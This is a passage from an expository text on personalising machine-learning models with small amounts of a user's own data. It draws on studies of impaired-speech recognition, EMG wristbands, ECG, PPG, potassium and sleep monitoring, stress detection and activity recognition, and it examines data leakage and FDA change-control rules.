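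In-context examples are a compromise between shared and personal models. In *The Universal Personalizer*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to adapt to a speaker from a few recordings in its prompt. Many of their training examples contained ten recordings with transcripts from one person, followed by an eleventh to transcribe. Only mistakes on the eleventh counted, so the model had to learn to use the other ten. The rest left out the first ten, to keep the model accurate for people who haven't supplied any recordings. The table gives word error rates for Euphonia speakers who were not in the training data.

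| The user's own phrases in the prompt | 0 | 5 | 10 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 35.8% | 31.7% | 29.1% | 26.8% |
| After this training | 16.3% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 9.5% |

Nineteen phrases take only about a minute and a half to say. Five phrases from a different speaker raised the error rate from 16.3% to 18.8%, so the trained model was adapting to the voice. Five phrases worded like the new sentence worked nearly as well as 19 random ones, but Agarwal and colleagues could choose them only because they already knew the new sentence.

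On the recordings Agarwal and colleagues used to compare methods, their model had an error rate of 13.9% when given 19 phrases from the speaker as in-context examples. Tobin and colleagues' shared model had an error rate of 17.5%, and the personal models 11.3%. The comparison is rough because those two figures come from 1,134 recordings, while Agarwal and colleagues tested on 1,740. In-context examples didn't always beat a good shared model. On the competition's final test, Agarwal and colleagues' model had an error rate of 9.5% with ten phrases from each speaker, while the winner had 8.1% with none.

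With in-context examples, a new user can start almost at once, but every request needs a large model. For now, this looks like the better way to begin, and fine-tuning is worth the effort for people who can record more speech and still get too many errors.

### Who is still left out

People with severe speech impairments gain the most from every method but still end up with the least accurate recognisers. With all their recordings, 31% of the severely impaired speakers in Tobin and Tomanek's study missed the target for home automation and 48% missed the one for conversation. With 19 phrases, Agarwal and colleagues' model got 26.7% of severely impaired speakers' words wrong, compared with 4.2% for people with mild impairments.

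The published curves also leave out people who tire quickly, because Tobin and Tomanek included only speakers who had recorded more than 1,000 phrases. They cite a report that recording 1,500 phrases takes four to seven hours. People who can manage only ten phrases at a time may have more severe or less stable impairments than anyone in the study, so the share of them who would succeed with 50 phrases could well be lower than 63%. Corrections made in daily use are a less tiring way to collect labels. The German speaker supplied 8.8 hours of speech that way, but only after the app had become good enough to use.

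A recording may not stay useful for long if the disease is progressive. According to *An analysis of degenerating speech due to progressive dysarthria on ASR performance* (2022), between 80% and 95% of people with ALS develop dysarthria that gets worse, and a model fitted to their earlier speech is likely to lose accuracy. They then have to make new recordings when speaking is harder. In-context examples should be easier to keep up to date, because an app can replace old phrases with new ones without training the model, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this on speech that changes.

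Language is another barrier. Every speaker in the Speech Accessibility Project competition was recorded in English, and Tobin and colleagues suggest collecting impaired speech in other languages too. Until then, a speaker of Hungarian or Czech has to rely mainly on personal recordings and on what the base model learned from typical speech. Recognition can be even harder in a speaker's second language. Condado often needs English for his work, but he pronounces it so much less clearly than Portuguese that even Lobo, who has known him for over 25 years, barely understands him. Condado expects that a personal English model would need far more recordings than the Portuguese one, and plans to have Whisper translate his Portuguese instead.

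All these methods need audible speech. For people who can no longer produce it, researchers are trying to decode silent speech from the electrical activity of muscles, a signal that also differs from person to person.

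## A muscle-sensing wristband and the worth of twenty minutes

Surface electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to record the electrical pulses that muscles produce when they contract. Meta has used it in a wristband that lets people control a computer with hand movements. In *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, Kaifosh and Reardon (2025) describe how their team at Meta trained models for the band on recordings from thousands of people, then fine-tuned the handwriting model on up to 20 minutes of writing from each of 40 new people. They varied both the amount of pooled data and the number of personal minutes, so they could work out how much more pooled data would give the same improvement as a given number of personal minutes.

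The signal starts in the spinal cord with a motor nerve cell, which connects to many fibres of a single muscle. When the cell fires, all its fibres contract together and produce a pulse large enough to reach the skin. The band records 16 channels from electrodes around the wrist and samples each one 2,000 times a second. To write, the wearer holds their fingers together as if around a pen and forms letters on a table or their leg. The model turns the signals into characters.

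Twenty first-time users of the handwriting model wrote a median of 20.9 words per minute. Other people managed 25.1 writing with a finger on a touch surface, and 36 is typical for a phone keyboard. About 80% of newcomers needed coaching, mainly to write faster and more smoothly, so the users were adapting to the model as well. Meta began offering handwriting to early-access users of its Ray-Ban Display glasses in August 2026, according to Ubergizmo's *Ray-Ban Display* (2026).

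### Why one wearer's model fails on another

Kaifosh and Reardon first trained a separate model for each of 100 people to recognise nine finger and thumb gestures, using two, three or four sessions from each person and testing on another session. A session is one wearing of the band, so the band's position on the wrist shifts slightly between sessions. Training on more sessions made a model much better for the same person. The models missed far more gestures when tested on other people, and extra sessions barely helped. For 98 of the 100 people, their own model worked better than any of the other 99.

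In *emg2qwerty*, Sivakumar, Seely and colleagues (2024) write that the signals differ because of people's anatomy, the position of the band, and the way each person makes the movement. In Kaifosh and Reardon's recordings, the same gesture from two people often looked as different as two separate gestures. Kaifosh and Reardon looked for groups of similar people, which would have let a developer train one model per group, but found no obvious ones. No model trained on one person worked well for people in general either.

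This is mostly an input shift. The signal for a letter varies from wrist to wrist, but the right answer is the letter the person meant to write, and a single model can learn to handle the variation given enough examples. Kaifosh and Reardon saw this in a gesture model trained on thousands of people. From one layer to the next, the gesture explained a growing share of the variation in the model's internal features, while the share explained by the wearer's identity did not grow.

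For some tasks, a model trained on a hundred people still works poorly for a new person. Sivakumar and colleagues recorded people touch-typing with a band on each wrist and trained a base model on 100 of them. Its character error rate for eight new people was 51.8%. The researchers consider a model usable at about 10%. A model trained from scratch on each new person's own sessions reached 9.6%, and fine-tuning the base model on the same sessions reached 7.0%. Although the base model was unusable for new people on its own, fine-tuning it gave over a quarter fewer errors than training from scratch.

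### How error falls with more people

For handwriting, Kaifosh and Reardon trained base models on between 25 and 6,527 people, who gave about 75 minutes of writing each. They fitted this formula to the character error rate, in per cent, on people outside the training data:

2.1 + 26.1 × N^(−0.36) + 3.6 × D^(−4.04)

N is the number of people in hundreds, and D is the number of weights in millions. The largest model has 60.2 million weights, which makes the last term practically zero. (The exponent of −4.04 means little by itself, because the curve for model size rests on just two sizes.) For the largest model, the formula gives these error rates:

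| People in the training data | 25 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,527 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character error rate | 45% | 28% | 18% | 12% | 8% |

The middle term, the part of the error that more people can remove, is a power law. Each doubling of the number of people cuts it by about 22%, so halving it takes about seven times as many people. Reducing the total error from 8% to 5% would require around 45,000 people, if the curve continues that far. The first term, 2.1%, would remain however many people took part. It includes errors that the signal can't resolve and probably mistakes in the labels, since the label is the text the person was supposed to write. In a sample that Meta checked against a touch surface, people had written about 98% of the characters correctly.

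Meta already had over 6,500 people in its training set and would have needed tens of thousands more to gain the next few points of accuracy, which is why a company might turn to personal data.

### Twenty minutes from each of 40 people

The personalisation experiment used 40 people whose data was not used to train the base models. For each person, Kaifosh and Reardon held out three sessions for testing, one each of writing on a table, on the leg while seated and on the leg while standing. From the remaining sessions they drew 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 minutes of labelled writing. They then tuned all the model's weights for 300 passes through that data, without stopping early.

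They lowered the learning rate as the base model's training set grew, so that training on one person changed the weights in smaller steps when the base model was already good. The rate for the largest training set was about a tenth of the rate for 25 people. This has a similar purpose to choosing a smaller w in the walking example when users differ less from the prediction.

Twenty minutes of data contains only a little over 400 words, because people copied prompts at about 21 words a minute, pauses included. The labels are also easy to collect, because the user only has to copy what appears on a screen and the training method doesn't need to know when each letter began.

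Fine-tuning reduced the average error for every base model and every amount of personal data. With a base model trained on 6,400 people, 20 minutes of personal data reduced the error rate by 16%. On an error rate of about 8%, that is between one and two fewer wrong characters per hundred. The reduction was larger for base models trained on fewer people. For a base model trained on 25 people, the figures imply that 20 minutes cut the error rate roughly in half.

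The 2024 preprint of the study, *A generic noninvasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, reported that personalisation improved input speed by up to 30%. That figure is a best case and measures speed, so it isn't directly comparable with the 16%.

The test used separate sessions, so the band had moved since the training recordings, as it would in daily use. But the 20 minutes were sampled at random from all of a person's other sessions, so they covered several band positions. Someone who recorded 20 minutes in one sitting would give the model only one position to learn from and would probably gain less. The test also used recordings, so people couldn't adjust their writing in response to the model's mistakes.

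### The exchange rate between personal and pooled minutes

Kaifosh and Reardon asked how much more data from other people would have reduced a base model's error as much as fine-tuning did. For the model trained on data from 25 people, fine-tuning on 20 minutes of one person's data reduced error as much as adding 14,000 minutes from other people, about seven times the 1,900 minutes in its original training set. For a model trained on data from 200 people, adding 14,000 minutes from others reduced error only about as much as fine-tuning on one minute of personal data.

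As the base model improves, personal data reduce the error by less, but the benefit of adding pooled data shrinks even faster. According to the formula, 14,000 extra minutes of pooled data (about 180 more people) would cut the error of the 25-person model from 45% to 22%, and that of the 200-person model from 22% to 18%. For a model built on 6,400 people, the same addition would cut the error by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

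One minute of personal data was therefore worth 700 minutes of pooled data for the first model and about 14,000 for the second. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because the first minute of personal data usually helps more than later ones, and the 700 is an average over 20 minutes.

By the same formula, matching the 16% improvement at 6,400 people with pooled data would take about twice as many people, or some 480,000 more minutes of data (nearly 8,000 hours). This estimate extends the curve beyond the data that Kaifosh and Reardon fitted it to, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

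Pooled recordings help everyone who wears the band, so collecting more of them can still take less total time than having each user record their own. If 20 minutes from one user are worth 480,000 minutes from other people, the two approaches take the same total recording time at 24,000 users. A company with a million customers would need far less recording time if it enlarged the shared training set, but it would have to pay for that time, whereas customers record their own 20 minutes for free.

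### Who gained and who lost

With the largest base model, fine-tuning on 20 minutes of each person's data improved accuracy for 35 of the 40 people (88%). The median improvement was 8.35%, about half the 16% reported for a base model trained on almost as many people.

The figures differ because they summarise the results in different ways. The 8.35% comes from working out each person's own improvement and taking the middle one. The 16% compares the error of the whole group before and after. (Kaifosh and Reardon call it an improvement in "median performance", but the graph behind it plots averages.) People with high error rates contribute most of the group's errors, so large improvements for them pull the group figure up. Five invented users show the effect:

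| User | Error before | Error after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | 3.2% | −7% |
| B | 4.0% | 3.8% | 5% |
| C | 5.0% | 4.6% | 8% |
| D | 10.0% | 8.5% | 15% |
| E | 28.0% | 22.0% | 21% |
| Average error | 10.0% | 8.4% | 16% |

The average error falls by 16%, but the median user improves by 8% and user A ends up with a worse model. The median is the better guide to what a new customer can expect, while the 16% average is more useful to a developer estimating how many errors will disappear across the group.

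The real results followed this pattern. People for whom the base model made the most errors tended to improve the most, even relative to their original error rate. The correlation between original error rate and improvement ranged from 0.45 to 0.71, depending on the base model, so the original error rate accounts for a fifth to a half of the variation in improvement. With the largest training set, the people who got worse results had started with low error rates, consistent with the walking example.

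Kaifosh and Reardon also checked whether the models had adapted to individuals or had learned something useful for all 40 people, such as the kind of text in the prompts. When they tested each person's tuned model on the other 39 people, it beat the base model in only 7% of pairs and typically made about 9% more errors.

Kaifosh and Reardon repeated the experiment with early stopping, ending the training when the error on held-out data was lowest, and the few well-served people who had lost accuracy no longer did. But they used the test data to decide when to stop, which makes a loss of accuracy unlikely almost by construction. They acknowledge this, and add that in practice the user would have to supply extra labelled data to determine when to stop.

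Collecting those extra labels could take more effort than the improvement is worth. Suppose a well-served user's error rate drops from 5% to 4.6%, and exactly one of the two models is right on 3% of characters. By the earlier calculation for testing two models on the same examples, confirming this gain takes about 15,000 characters, or well over two hours of writing. Confirming a drop from 20% to 15%, where exactly one model is right on 12% of characters, takes only about 370 characters, or three to four minutes. Both figures assume that errors occur independently. An acceptance gate would therefore work best for users with large improvements, who are the least likely to need one.

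It may be simpler to personalise only for people the base model works badly for, as Kaifosh and Reardon suggest. A user who copies text for three minutes produces about 300 characters, enough to distinguish a 20% error rate from a 5% one. Users with low error rates could then keep the base model and skip the other 17 minutes.

### Silent speech from 27 people

Few research groups can record thousands of people. In *Multi-Subject Pretraining Enables Short-Calibration Personalization for Closed-Corpus Surface EMG Speech Decoding*, Le, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 27 people, none of whom had impaired speech. Each person spoke or silently mouthed 50 sentences while eight electrode channels recorded from the lower face and neck. For each person in turn, the researchers started with a published model of a single speaker, trained it on the other 26 people to make a base model,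 and then fine-tuned that model on the person's own recordings. The table gives average character error rates.

| Minutes from the new person | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | about 13 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character error rate | 49.3% | 25.4% | 20.5% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 21.7% |

The first minute gave more than three quarters of the improvement that ten minutes gave. The slightly worse result with all the data may be due to chance or to the training schedule, because making a fixed number of passes through more recordings updates the weights more times.

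Short calibration only worked with a good base model. When Le and colleagues trained the base model on a single other person, the error rate after fine-tuning was 74.4%, and with three people it was still above 68%. It fell by 38 points between five and 15 people, and hadn't levelled off at 26. In Meta's calculation, personal and pooled data can replace each other, but here the personal data was almost useless without enough pooled data.

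Le and colleagues don't count how many people fine-tuning harmed, but people who started with higher error rates improved more, on average, than people with lower ones. The standard deviation of the error rate between people fell from 20.8 points before fine-tuning to 13.3 points after it, which could not have happened otherwise. Some of this could be chance, since each person's test contained only ten recordings.

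A much bigger limitation is that the model had already seen the test sentences, spoken by other people. When Le and colleagues removed those sentences from the training data, the error rate rose to 78.6% and almost every word was wrong. Three minutes may be enough to adapt a model that recognises a fixed list of phrases, which could be useful to someone who can't speak. Nothing in the study suggests it would be enough for free conversation, or for a later day when the electrodes sit in slightly different places.

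### Six seconds of labels, and no labels at all

Ma, Jiang and Nazarpour (2025) used even less personal data in *Pre-training, personalization, and self-calibration*. Their model recognised five hand gestures and rest from 15 sensors around the forearm. For each of 28 people, they trained a base model on the other 27, then fine-tuned it on six seconds of that person's data, one second for each gesture and one for rest. Average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.7%.

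They then let the model keep adapting over two days without more labels. One method sorted new signals into clusters and treated each cluster as a gesture. The other, CORAL, matched the statistics of the features in the old and new data. Accuracy rose to 85.4% with the first method and 87.0% with the second, so the unlabelled data added more than the six seconds of labelled data had.

CORAL and a similar kind of pseudo-labelling didn't help with the Amazon reviews. The difference makes sense if harsh and generous reviewers are a concept shift and muscle signals are mainly an input shift. When only the inputs shift, a model can adapt without labels, because each cluster of signals still corresponds to the same gesture. This was easier in the experiment than it would be in daily life, because every gesture occurred equally often in each block of tests. A real user might make one gesture a hundred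 times and another not at all.

Ma and colleagues report averages, so some people may have lost accuracy. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of base model. A random forest, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, reached 76.3% without personal data, about the same as the neural network after fine-tuning. With personal data, it reached 84.4%. The larger, more flexible neural network was the worse choice with only 27 people to learn from.

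Fine-tuning may not always be necessary either. In *Personalising a Cross-User Surface Electromyography Encoder Under a Small Calibration Budget*, Odeyemi and Zhang (2026) compared four ways of adapting a gesture model to new users with a few repetitions of each gesture. Tuning all the weights was the most accurate, but they got much of the benefit by leaving the model unchanged and comparing each new signal with typical examples of the user's gestures. A wristband could do this while someone is wearing it, without a training run.

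Base models trained on able-bodied people may fail for those who would benefit most from muscle control. In *Intact-to-Amputee Transfer in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding* (2026), Odeyemi and Zhang tested a gesture model on eleven people who had lost a hand and part of the forearm. The model didn't work for them until it had labelled data from the new user. With three repetitions of each gesture, it was more accurate for all eleven than a classifier trained on that person alone, which is what a clinic would normally use. Training on forty able-bodied people worked better for a new amputee than training on ten other amputees, and combining the two groups worked best.

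## Heart, sleep and stress monitors

The heart is a muscle too, and electrodes on the skin can pick up its electrical activity. The resulting recording is an electrocardiogram (ECG). Watches and even shirts can now record one for weeks. Li and Boulanger (2020), in *A Survey of Heart Anomaly Detection Using Ambulatory Electrocardiogram (ECG)*, point out that doctors usually have no time to read such long recordings, so developers train models to find the abnormal heartbeats. Most studies sort beats into four classes:

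- **Normal beats** include any that don't fit the other three classes.
- **Supraventricular ectopic beats** come early, from a point above the heart's main pumping chambers (the ventricles). They are common, and stress or too much caffeine can cause them.
- **Ventricular ectopic beats** start in the ventricles. Three or more in a row can lead to ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver instead of pumping.
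- **Fusion beats** occur when a normal beat and a ventricular one coincide and their signals merge.

Heartbeats of the same class vary in shape between patients. This is mainly an input shift, though a shape that is normal for one patient may be a warning sign in another.

In 1997 Yu Hen Hu and two co-authors published an early way of adapting a classifier to a patient. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic ECG Classification Using Continuous Wavelet Transform and Convolutional Neural Network*, describe how it works. A global classifier learns from other patients' recordings. A doctor then labels five minutes of the new patient's ECG, and a local classifier learns from those. The final system is a mixture of experts, which combines the two classifiers' answers. In general, a mixture of experts gives each class the probability

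g(x) × local + (1 − g(x)) × global,

where g(x) is a weight between 0 and 1. It plays the same part as w in the walking app, except that it can change from one beat x to the next. The system found 82.6% of the abnormal beats it was looking for, and 77.7% of its alarms were correct. Wang and colleagues add that patient-specific methods have seen limited clinical use, because each new patient needs a doctor to label beats and an engineer to tune the model.

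### Gains for each kind of heartbeat

Heartbeat researchers mostly use the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which has 48 half-hour recordings from 47 people, with every beat labelled by cardiologists. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Patient-Specific Deep Architectural Model for ECG Classification*, trained a neural network on 22 of the recordings and tested it on 22 others. They then fine-tuned a copy for each test patient on the first 300 beats of that patient's recording, about four minutes, and tested it on the rest. The table gives results in per cent.

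| Kind of beat | Found by base model | Found after tuning | Base model's labels that were right | Right after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3 | 99.0 | 93.0 | 98.4 |
| Supraventricular | 15.4 | 71.4 | 47.3 | 94.4 |
| Ventricular | 60.4 | 93.3 | 66.8 | 93.3 |
| Fusion | 0.5 | 82.7 | 0.2 | 58.5 |

Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 97.5%. But 89.0% of the test beats were normal, so a model that labeled every beat normal would have scored almost as well as the base model. Results for each class therefore matter more here than overall accuracy.

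Much of the improvement came from starting with a poor base model. Luo and colleagues list four earlier systems that used no data from the test patients. These found 56% to 86% of supraventricular beats and 85% to 92% of ventricular ones, so the best of them found ventricular beats about as well as the personalised network. Personal tuning looks better on false alarms. When the tuned network labelled a beat supraventricular, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 34% to 57% for the four general systems. But four other patient-specific systems were right only 47% to 68% of the time, so personal data can't be the whole reason.

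General models have also improved since 2017. Wang and colleagues tested their general model on the same 22 recordings, without any personal data, and report an overall sensitivity (the share of beats found) of 67.5%. If they averaged over the four classes as Luo and colleagues did, that figure is comparable with the 2017 base model's 42.9% before tuning and 86.6% after. The better general model would then have provided more than half the improvement that tuning did.

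### Abnormal beats missing from the personal set

Luo and colleagues also varied the number of personal beats. Results for supraventricular and ventricular beats levelled off after about 80 personal beats, or little more than a minute. Results for fusion beats took 240 to 300 to level off, because most of the fusion beats in the test data come from one patient and begin only after two minutes. With only 80 beats, that patient's model would have had almost no examples to learn from. The 82.7% for fusion beats is therefore weak evidence about patients in general. Judging from the published counts, the 6,600 personal beats from all 22 patients included only 35 fusion beats.

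An ordinary patient's first five minutes will often contain no abnormal beats at all. Suppose someone has ten ventricular beats an hour, or 240 a day, at random times. The expected number in five minutes is 10/12, and the chance of seeing none is

e^(−10/12) ≈ 43%.

Someone who averages two abnormal beats an hour has an 85% chance of having none in a given five minutes, if the beats occur independently. Real abnormal beats tend to come in clusters, which raises that chance. The MIT-BIH recordings understate the problem because 25 of the 48 were chosen for their rare but clinically important rhythms.

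A model tuned on a five-minute recording that contains only normal beats may learn to label every beat normal, just as a text classifier tuned on examples of a single class may learn to always predict that class. It could then miss ventricular beats that the base model would have detected. A held-out set from the same five minutes wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would also contain only normal beats.

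A mixture of experts can reduce this danger if the local classifier's weight, g, depends on how familiar the beat is. Suppose the local classifier, trained only on normal beats, gives a strange beat a 5% chance of being ventricular, while the global classifier gives it 80%. With g = 0.9, the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 12.5%, and the system does not raise an alarm. With g = 0.2, it is 65%, and the system does. The gate therefore has to lower g when the five minutes of training data contained nothing like the beat.

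Another remedy is to keep other patients' abnormal beats in the training data. Wang and colleagues describe a network that Ince and co-authors trained on the patient's first five minutes of data and representative beats from the general training recordings. It detected 84.6% of ventricular and 63.5% of supraventricular beats. A developer can also test personalised models on other patients' recordings and reject any that has become worse at detecting those patients' abnormal beats.

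### Heart rate from an optical sensor

Many wearables measure the pulse by shining light into the skin, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). In *Unlocking the Specialization Capability of PPG Foundation Models for Wearable Signals*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) started from four models that other groups had pretrained on large collections of pulse recordings. They removed the parts of each model that mattered least for estimating heart rate, then tuned only the most important of the remaining parts. They tuned each model separately for each of 15 wearers and tested it on later data from the same person.

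| Pretrained model | Squared error before personal tuning | After | Reduction | Wearers who did not improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaPaGei-S | 96.6 | 56.6 | 41% | 0 of 15 |
| PaPaGei-P | 79.7 | 48.3 | 39% | 1 of 15 |
| Pulse-PPG | 70.2 | 49.2 | 30% | 2 of 15 |
| AnyPPG | 35.3 | 33.2 | 6% | 3 of 15 |

The more accurate a model was before personal tuning, the less tuning helped and the more wearers it failed to help. AnyPPG was more accurate without tuning than the other three models were with it, and its average error was about 3.5 beats per minute both before and after.

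A new user would probably gain more from personal tuning than these numbers show, because Du and colleagues had already trained each model on earlier recordings from the same 15 people. Tuning only had to add what was specific to one person and to the later part of the recording.

### Potassium levels from two records at a time

A doctor can label hundreds of heartbeats in one sitting, but labelling an ECG for hyperkalaemia (too much potassium in the blood) requires a blood test. Hyperkalaemia can stop the heart. It changes the shape of the ECG, but physicians reading ECGs catch only 34% to 43% of cases, according to figures that Chiu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) cite in *Using Deep Transfer Learning to Detect Hyperkalemia From Ambulatory Electrocardiogram Monitors*. They trained a base model on records from 1,439 intensive-care patients. Each record was the ten minutes of ECG before a blood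 test, labelled "high" or "normal" based on the result.

They then personalised the model for 16 other patients in up to five rounds, with each round adding one high and one normal record. They froze the early layers, replaced the final layer with a randomly initialised one, and trained the later blocks.

| Personal records used | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60.4% | 89.5% | 94.2% | 98.0% |

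Two records contain well over a thousand heartbeats but only two blood-test results. Those two labels helped a lot even though the base model had learned from more than 2,600 records, possibly because of how Chiu and colleagues assembled that larger set. Its high records came from 721 patients and its normal ones from 718, which add up to exactly the total of 1,439, so apparently no patient supplied both. The base model could therefore do well by learning what kind of patient tends to have high potassium, such as someone with kidney disease. That doesn't help it tell one patient's high days from the same patient's normal days, but a high and a normal record from one person provide that comparison.

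The comparison may reflect differences other than potassium, though. If a patient's high readings all came from one bad week, the ECGs from that week also share drugs, illness and perhaps electrode positions. Chiu and colleagues held out a quarter of each patient's records for testing, but they don't say whether these came from a later period. The model may partly have learned to recognise the week. The test sets were also tiny, with only four records for a patient who had 16.

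Few patients could use the method as it stands. To be included, a patient needed at least eight records with high potassium and eight with normal potassium, and only 16 of the 5,385 eligible patients had them. Requiring one record of each kind would be more realistic, but a patient whose potassium has never been high would still have no examples of the dangerous class, just as five quiet minutes of ECG contain none.

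### Sixty nights with one label

Winger, Chellamuthu and colleagues (2024), in *Fine tuned personalized machine learning models to detect insomnia risk*, studied far more people but had vaguer labels. Their data came from 1,480 owners of a smart bed that records heart rate, breathing and movement. Several of the researchers work for the bed's manufacturer, Sleep Number. The owners filled in an insomnia questionnaire up to four times, six weeks apart, and a score above a threshold counted as a risk of insomnia. For each sleeper, the researchers trained a general model on everyone else, tuned it on 1 to 60 days of the sleeper's own data, and tested it on the remaining nights.

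The table gives results for the lowest threshold. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Days of personal data | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy | 52% | 80% | 82% | 82% | 80% | 80% |

One night of personal data appeared to turn a useless model into a fairly good one, and the next 59 added almost nothing. A simpler explanation is that the model learned the sleeper's questionnaire score. Winger and colleagues labelled each night with the score from the most recent questionnaire, so every night before the second questionnaire got the score from the first. The recordings began on 21 October and the second questionnaire went out 74 days later, on 3 January, so for most sleepers all 60 personal nights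 had the same label.

The training method fits this explanation. The model was a passive-aggressive classifier, which changes its weights only when it gets an example wrong or nearly wrong, and then by enough to correct it. If it gets the sleeper's first night wrong, it shifts towards the right answer. The sleeper's other nights have the same age and gender and a similar heart rate, so the model now gives them the same answer, and further nights with the same label change it little.

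The result may still be useful, because insomnia often persists and last month's score is a good guide to this month's. But the bed's data may add very little. A fair test would compare the personal model with a rule that repeats the sleeper's first questionnaire result. It would also test the model separately on people whose scores crossed the threshold during the study, since a monitor is only useful if it detects changes.

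### Stress and the wearer's unlabelled history

Developing a stress monitor for daily life would require asking wearers how they feel, and people differ in what they call stress. Researchers often avoid this problem by putting volunteers under stress in a laboratory and using the phase of the experiment as the label. Simon and Chetouani (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection*, used such recordings from 15 people. A wristband measured their pulse, skin temperature, movement and the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with sweating. The model classified each one-minute window as part of a neutral, stressful or amusing phase.

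Their method personalises the model without any labels from the wearer. A frozen general-purpose model of time series turns each window into a list of numbers. For every new window, the system finds the 16 most similar windows in the same wearer's history. A small network condenses these into a summary and uses it to calculate two sets of adjustments, γ and β. If f stands for the features that the stress model has computed from the new window, the system replaces them by

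γf + β.

The same reading can therefore lead to different answers for different wearers. The small network learns how to set γ and β from other people's labelled data, so a new wearer only has to wear the band and doesn't need to label any data.

| Data from the wearer | Average accuracy | Wearers who improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | |
| Unlabelled history | 87.9% | 71% |
| About 8 labelled windows | 88.1% | 71% |
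| About 40 labelled windows | 96.2% | 97% |

(The last column is an average over five training runs. The two bottom rows are for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.)

The improvement came from the wearer's own history. Accuracy fell to 78.9%, below the base model's, when the system could search only other people's recordings. It was 87.3% when the system could also use the wearer's history up to that moment, as a real device would.

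Averaged over the five runs, accuracy was lower with the unlabelled history for three of the 15 wearers, a drop the device could not detect without labels. Two lost 0.4 and 3.8 points. The third, who had started with the second-highest accuracy, fell from 96.4% to 89.9%.

### Neighbouring recordings in the training and test data

Leakage may have inflated the 96.2% result for 40 labelled windows. The windows last 60 seconds and a new one starts every three seconds, so two neighbouring windows share 57 seconds of signal. If one is in the personal set and the other in the test set, the model is tested on data it has almost entirely seen, which makes it look more accurate than it will be in use.

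Simon and Chetouani don't say how they chose the windows for tuning. The first 40 windows would cover only three minutes, all from the neutral phase that began every session. A model tuned on those alone would be unlikely to reach 96.2%, so they probably picked windows from across the session.

Suppose they picked 40 at random from a wearer's 736 windows. Consider a rule that ignores the signals and gives every other window the label of the nearest labelled window in time. It makes mistakes only around the two changes of phase. With n labelled windows, each change costs it on average about 1/(2(n + 1)) of all the windows, so its total error is about

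1/(n + 1) = 1/41 ≈ 2.4%.

Predicting each test window's label from only its time and the 40 labels would then be nearly 98% accurate, which is better than the tuned model. The model doesn't receive the time, but if the labelled windows are picked at random, about 88% of the test windows would overlap at least one of them, and the shared signal reveals nearly as much as the time would. With eight labelled windows, only about 35% would overlap one. Leakage would therefore increase with the amount of personal data and make extra labels look more valuable than they are.

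Heartbeat researchers have known about the problem for years. Wang and colleagues explain that when beats from the same recording are in both the training and test data, models reach almost 100% accuracy because they learn the patient's characteristics. The team therefore tests its models on patients who weren't in the training data.

*From Functional Nanomaterials to Trustworthy Wearable Sensing Systems* (Choi, Suvindran and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a model recognised physical activities with 99.85% accuracy when researchers split the data at random, and 85.1% when they tested it on people outside the training data. The model and the preparation of the data were the same in both cases. Choi and colleagues don't attribute the difference to leakage, and part of the 15-point gap is real improvement, because a model that has learned how a person walks is better at recognising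 that person's walking later, which is the purpose of training on personal data. To measure leakage alone, a researcher would have to test personal models on the same people twice, once with a random split and once with a split by time.

A split by time, like the one in Google's keyboard experiment, is stricter. Only windows at the boundary can overlap, and the person's condition may have changed by the time of the test. Luo and colleagues split their recordings this way, but their training and test beats came from the same half-hour, with the same electrodes in the same places. Their results therefore don't show how well a tuned model works days later. A split by time also fails if a label covers time on both sides of the boundary, as the sleepers' questionnaire scores did.

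### Labels from daily life

In *From Lab to Real World*, Stojchevska, De Brouwer and colleagues (2023) separated tuning data from test data more carefully. Eighteen people wore a wristband that recorded movement in their daily lives, and labelled their own activities in a phone app. For each activity, the researchers split each person's data at a single point in time, used one part for tuning and the other for testing, and discarded two minutes of data at the boundary.

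The starting model was trained on ten volunteers who cycled, ran, walked and stood still on request. Its balanced accuracy (the share of each activity correctly recognised, averaged across activities) was 100% on other volunteers from that group but only 62% in daily life. Training on personal data recovered much of the lost accuracy. Each person's full training set was at most 35 minutes long, depending on which activities they had recorded.

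| Share of the personal set used | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 62% | 70% | 73% | 76% | 78% | 79% |

Tuning made the model less accurate for four people. Stojchevska and colleagues suspect that the laboratory model was too fragile to tune on so little data, or that some of the personal labels were wrong. A second base model, trained on data from the other participants' daily lives, depended less on personal data. It was about 80% accurate without personal data and up to 85% accurate with it. When it was trained on all the available data, tuning helped everyone at least slightly.

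Some of the remaining gain may reflect how people label their data rather than how they move. For example, one person might count waiting at a red light as part of a walk, while another might not. A personal model can learn these habits and will then score higher when tested on the same person's labels. This is a measurement error in a step counter, but it may be what the wearer wants from a stress monitor that uses their own reports, because the wearer decides what counts as stress.

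### Medical devices that differ between patients

A monitor that detects dangerous heart rhythms is a medical device, and regulators are used to approving one version for everybody. For models that change after approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans, on which it issued final guidance in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will retrain and test the model, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The plan should also state whether a change will be the same in every device or will vary, for instance to suit individual patients. A patient-specific model is therefore possible under these rules if the manufacturer can describe in advance how it will tune and test the model.

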